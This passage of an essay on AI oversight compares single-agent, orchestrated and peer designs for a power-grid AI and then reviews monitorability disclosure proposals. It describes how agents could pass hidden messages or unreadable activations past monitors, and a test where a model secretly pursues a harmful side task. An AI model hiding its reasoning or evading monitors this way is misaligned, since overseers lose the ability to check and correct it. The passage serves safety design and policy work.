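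Incident reports show that something can happen, but not how often, because nobody knows how many similar systems ran without trouble or had trouble that no one noticed. Incident reports are much more useful for refuting an assumption than for supporting a design. One well-documented case of supposedly isolated agents exchanging messages is enough to show that their isolation failed.

Analogies with brains or firms should carry the least weight. They are useful for suggesting a design or a test, particularly when both systems share a mechanism, as when Amdahl's law limits both processors and office workers. Knight and Leveson's students wrote programs separately that still had errors in common, which gave researchers good reason to suspect that separately developed models would too. They could then test this by measuring the models' errors.

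An analogy to a safe system doesn't show that a design is safe, because the design may lack whatever made the original safe. Companies often require two employees to approve a large payment. This works partly because the employees have separate memories and each has something to lose. Two instances of one model share weights, so the same misleading invoice may fool both. Similarly, mice can often perform a task with one small area of cortex silenced, but that doesn't show that a network of agents would keep working without one of them. Engineers can test whether it would by disabling an agent.

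### An AI that operates a power grid

Suppose a company wants an AI system to run a regional power grid by setting each generator's output and choosing which lines to open or close. It could use a single agent, an orchestrator with one agent for each district, or district agents that negotiate as peers. The company should give little weight to whether the design resembles the physically spread-out grid, which may suggest a peer network, or the company's own management, which may suggest an orchestrator.

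Supply on a power grid has to match demand at every moment, so nobody can make the grid safe by switching everything off. On command, the system controlling the grid should stop issuing instructions, leave the grid stable and hand over to human operators. A design that can't do this is unsuitable even if it runs the grid more cheaply.

The next evidence to consider is the bounds on each design. If the agents exchange only text, all three designs have the same opaque serial depth, so that measure can't decide between them, but permissions can. Suppose two lines supply a city and either can carry the full load. Ordinary software could allow an agent to disconnect one line only if the other is connected. But if two peers check at the same moment and then each disconnect a different line, the city loses power. Franco and Gershenson make the general point that agents may be unsafe together even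 if each can be proved safe on its own.

A single agent, or an orchestrator that releases one instruction at a time, avoids this problem because the software can check the second instruction after the first has taken effect. Peers could do the same by passing a token, as the machines in Dijkstra's ring do, but taking turns would sacrifice some of the speed that makes a peer network attractive.

Next, the company should run all three designs on a simulated grid, with the same model, tools and token budget, and plant faults such as false readings, broken connections and a failed orchestrator. It should also measure how well a checker catches the planner's own mistakes. Suppose the planner proposes a harmful action once in 1,000 decisions, and the checker misses 10 per cent of harmful actions in general. If the checker's errors are independent of the planner's, a harmful action would get through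 once in 10,000 decisions. If the checker runs on the same model and misses half of the planner's mistakes, one would get through every 2,000 decisions on average.

Showing that fewer than one decision in 10,000 leads to a harmful action takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, by the 3/n rule. A simulator can run that many tests, but the result applies to the real grid only to the extent that the simulator resembles it.

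On present evidence, a single agent is the best starting point, with ordinary software to enforce its limits and a checker that simulates the physics instead of using another language model. An orchestrated team would make sense if the experiments showed that one agent couldn't keep up with every district. The peer network needs the most additional evidence, because every agent has to receive and obey a stop command. Its advantage would come in a storm that cut communications, when districts might have to manage alone. The company can test this by cutting the connections in the simulator.

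### What developers should disclose

The company could not check all of this itself. If it buys a model from an AI developer, it may not know whether the model loops its layers or whether instances can exchange activations instead of text. Redwood Research proposes that developers regularly report such facts about their general-purpose models, including internal prototypes, if these are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier.

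Outside evaluators would verify the reports. They could do this without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements. Developers would share their evidence about monitorability with outside experts, for example every six months. In one suggested test, a team uses first a simple prompt and then special training to get a model to secretly pursue a harmful side task during its normal work, while a monitor reads its reasoning. Each developer would also publish a policy on how it trades performance against monitorability.

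Redwood concedes that its proposal would require companies to share some intellectual property. A more serious objection is that opaque serial depth misses some forms of hidden communication. Agents that share part of the data a model stores for attention could pass each other unreadable information while adding little depth, so Redwood asks for a separate description of how agents communicate. Depth can also miss what a model learnt from other models. Sheffield and colleagues warn that a shallow model trained on a deeper one's outputs might learn to hide messages in its text, and they want developers to disclose such training.

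Others would rely more on direct measurements. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* recommends four indicators: how natural a model's reasoning is, how faithful it is, how well a monitor detects problems, and how much the reasoning helps the monitor. An audit found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed all four. In the online discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, one participant argues that relying on such tests alone will overestimate safety, and suggests commitments on both architecture and measured monitorability. Making both commitments seems right, since each covers some of what the other misses.

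Disclosure alone doesn't make developers choose a readable architecture. IAPS's *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* explains that everyone might benefit if developers kept their models monitorable, but each developer may fear losing to a competitor whose unreadable model is cheaper. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that monitorability scores guide choices of architecture, but says other considerations may override them. The strength of the competitive pressure depends on how much performance developers lose by keeping reasoning readable, which outsiders can't currently measure. Redwood also asks companies to disclose roughly what share of their research computing goes into architectures that could hide more reasoning, so that public debate can begin before such a model is finished.
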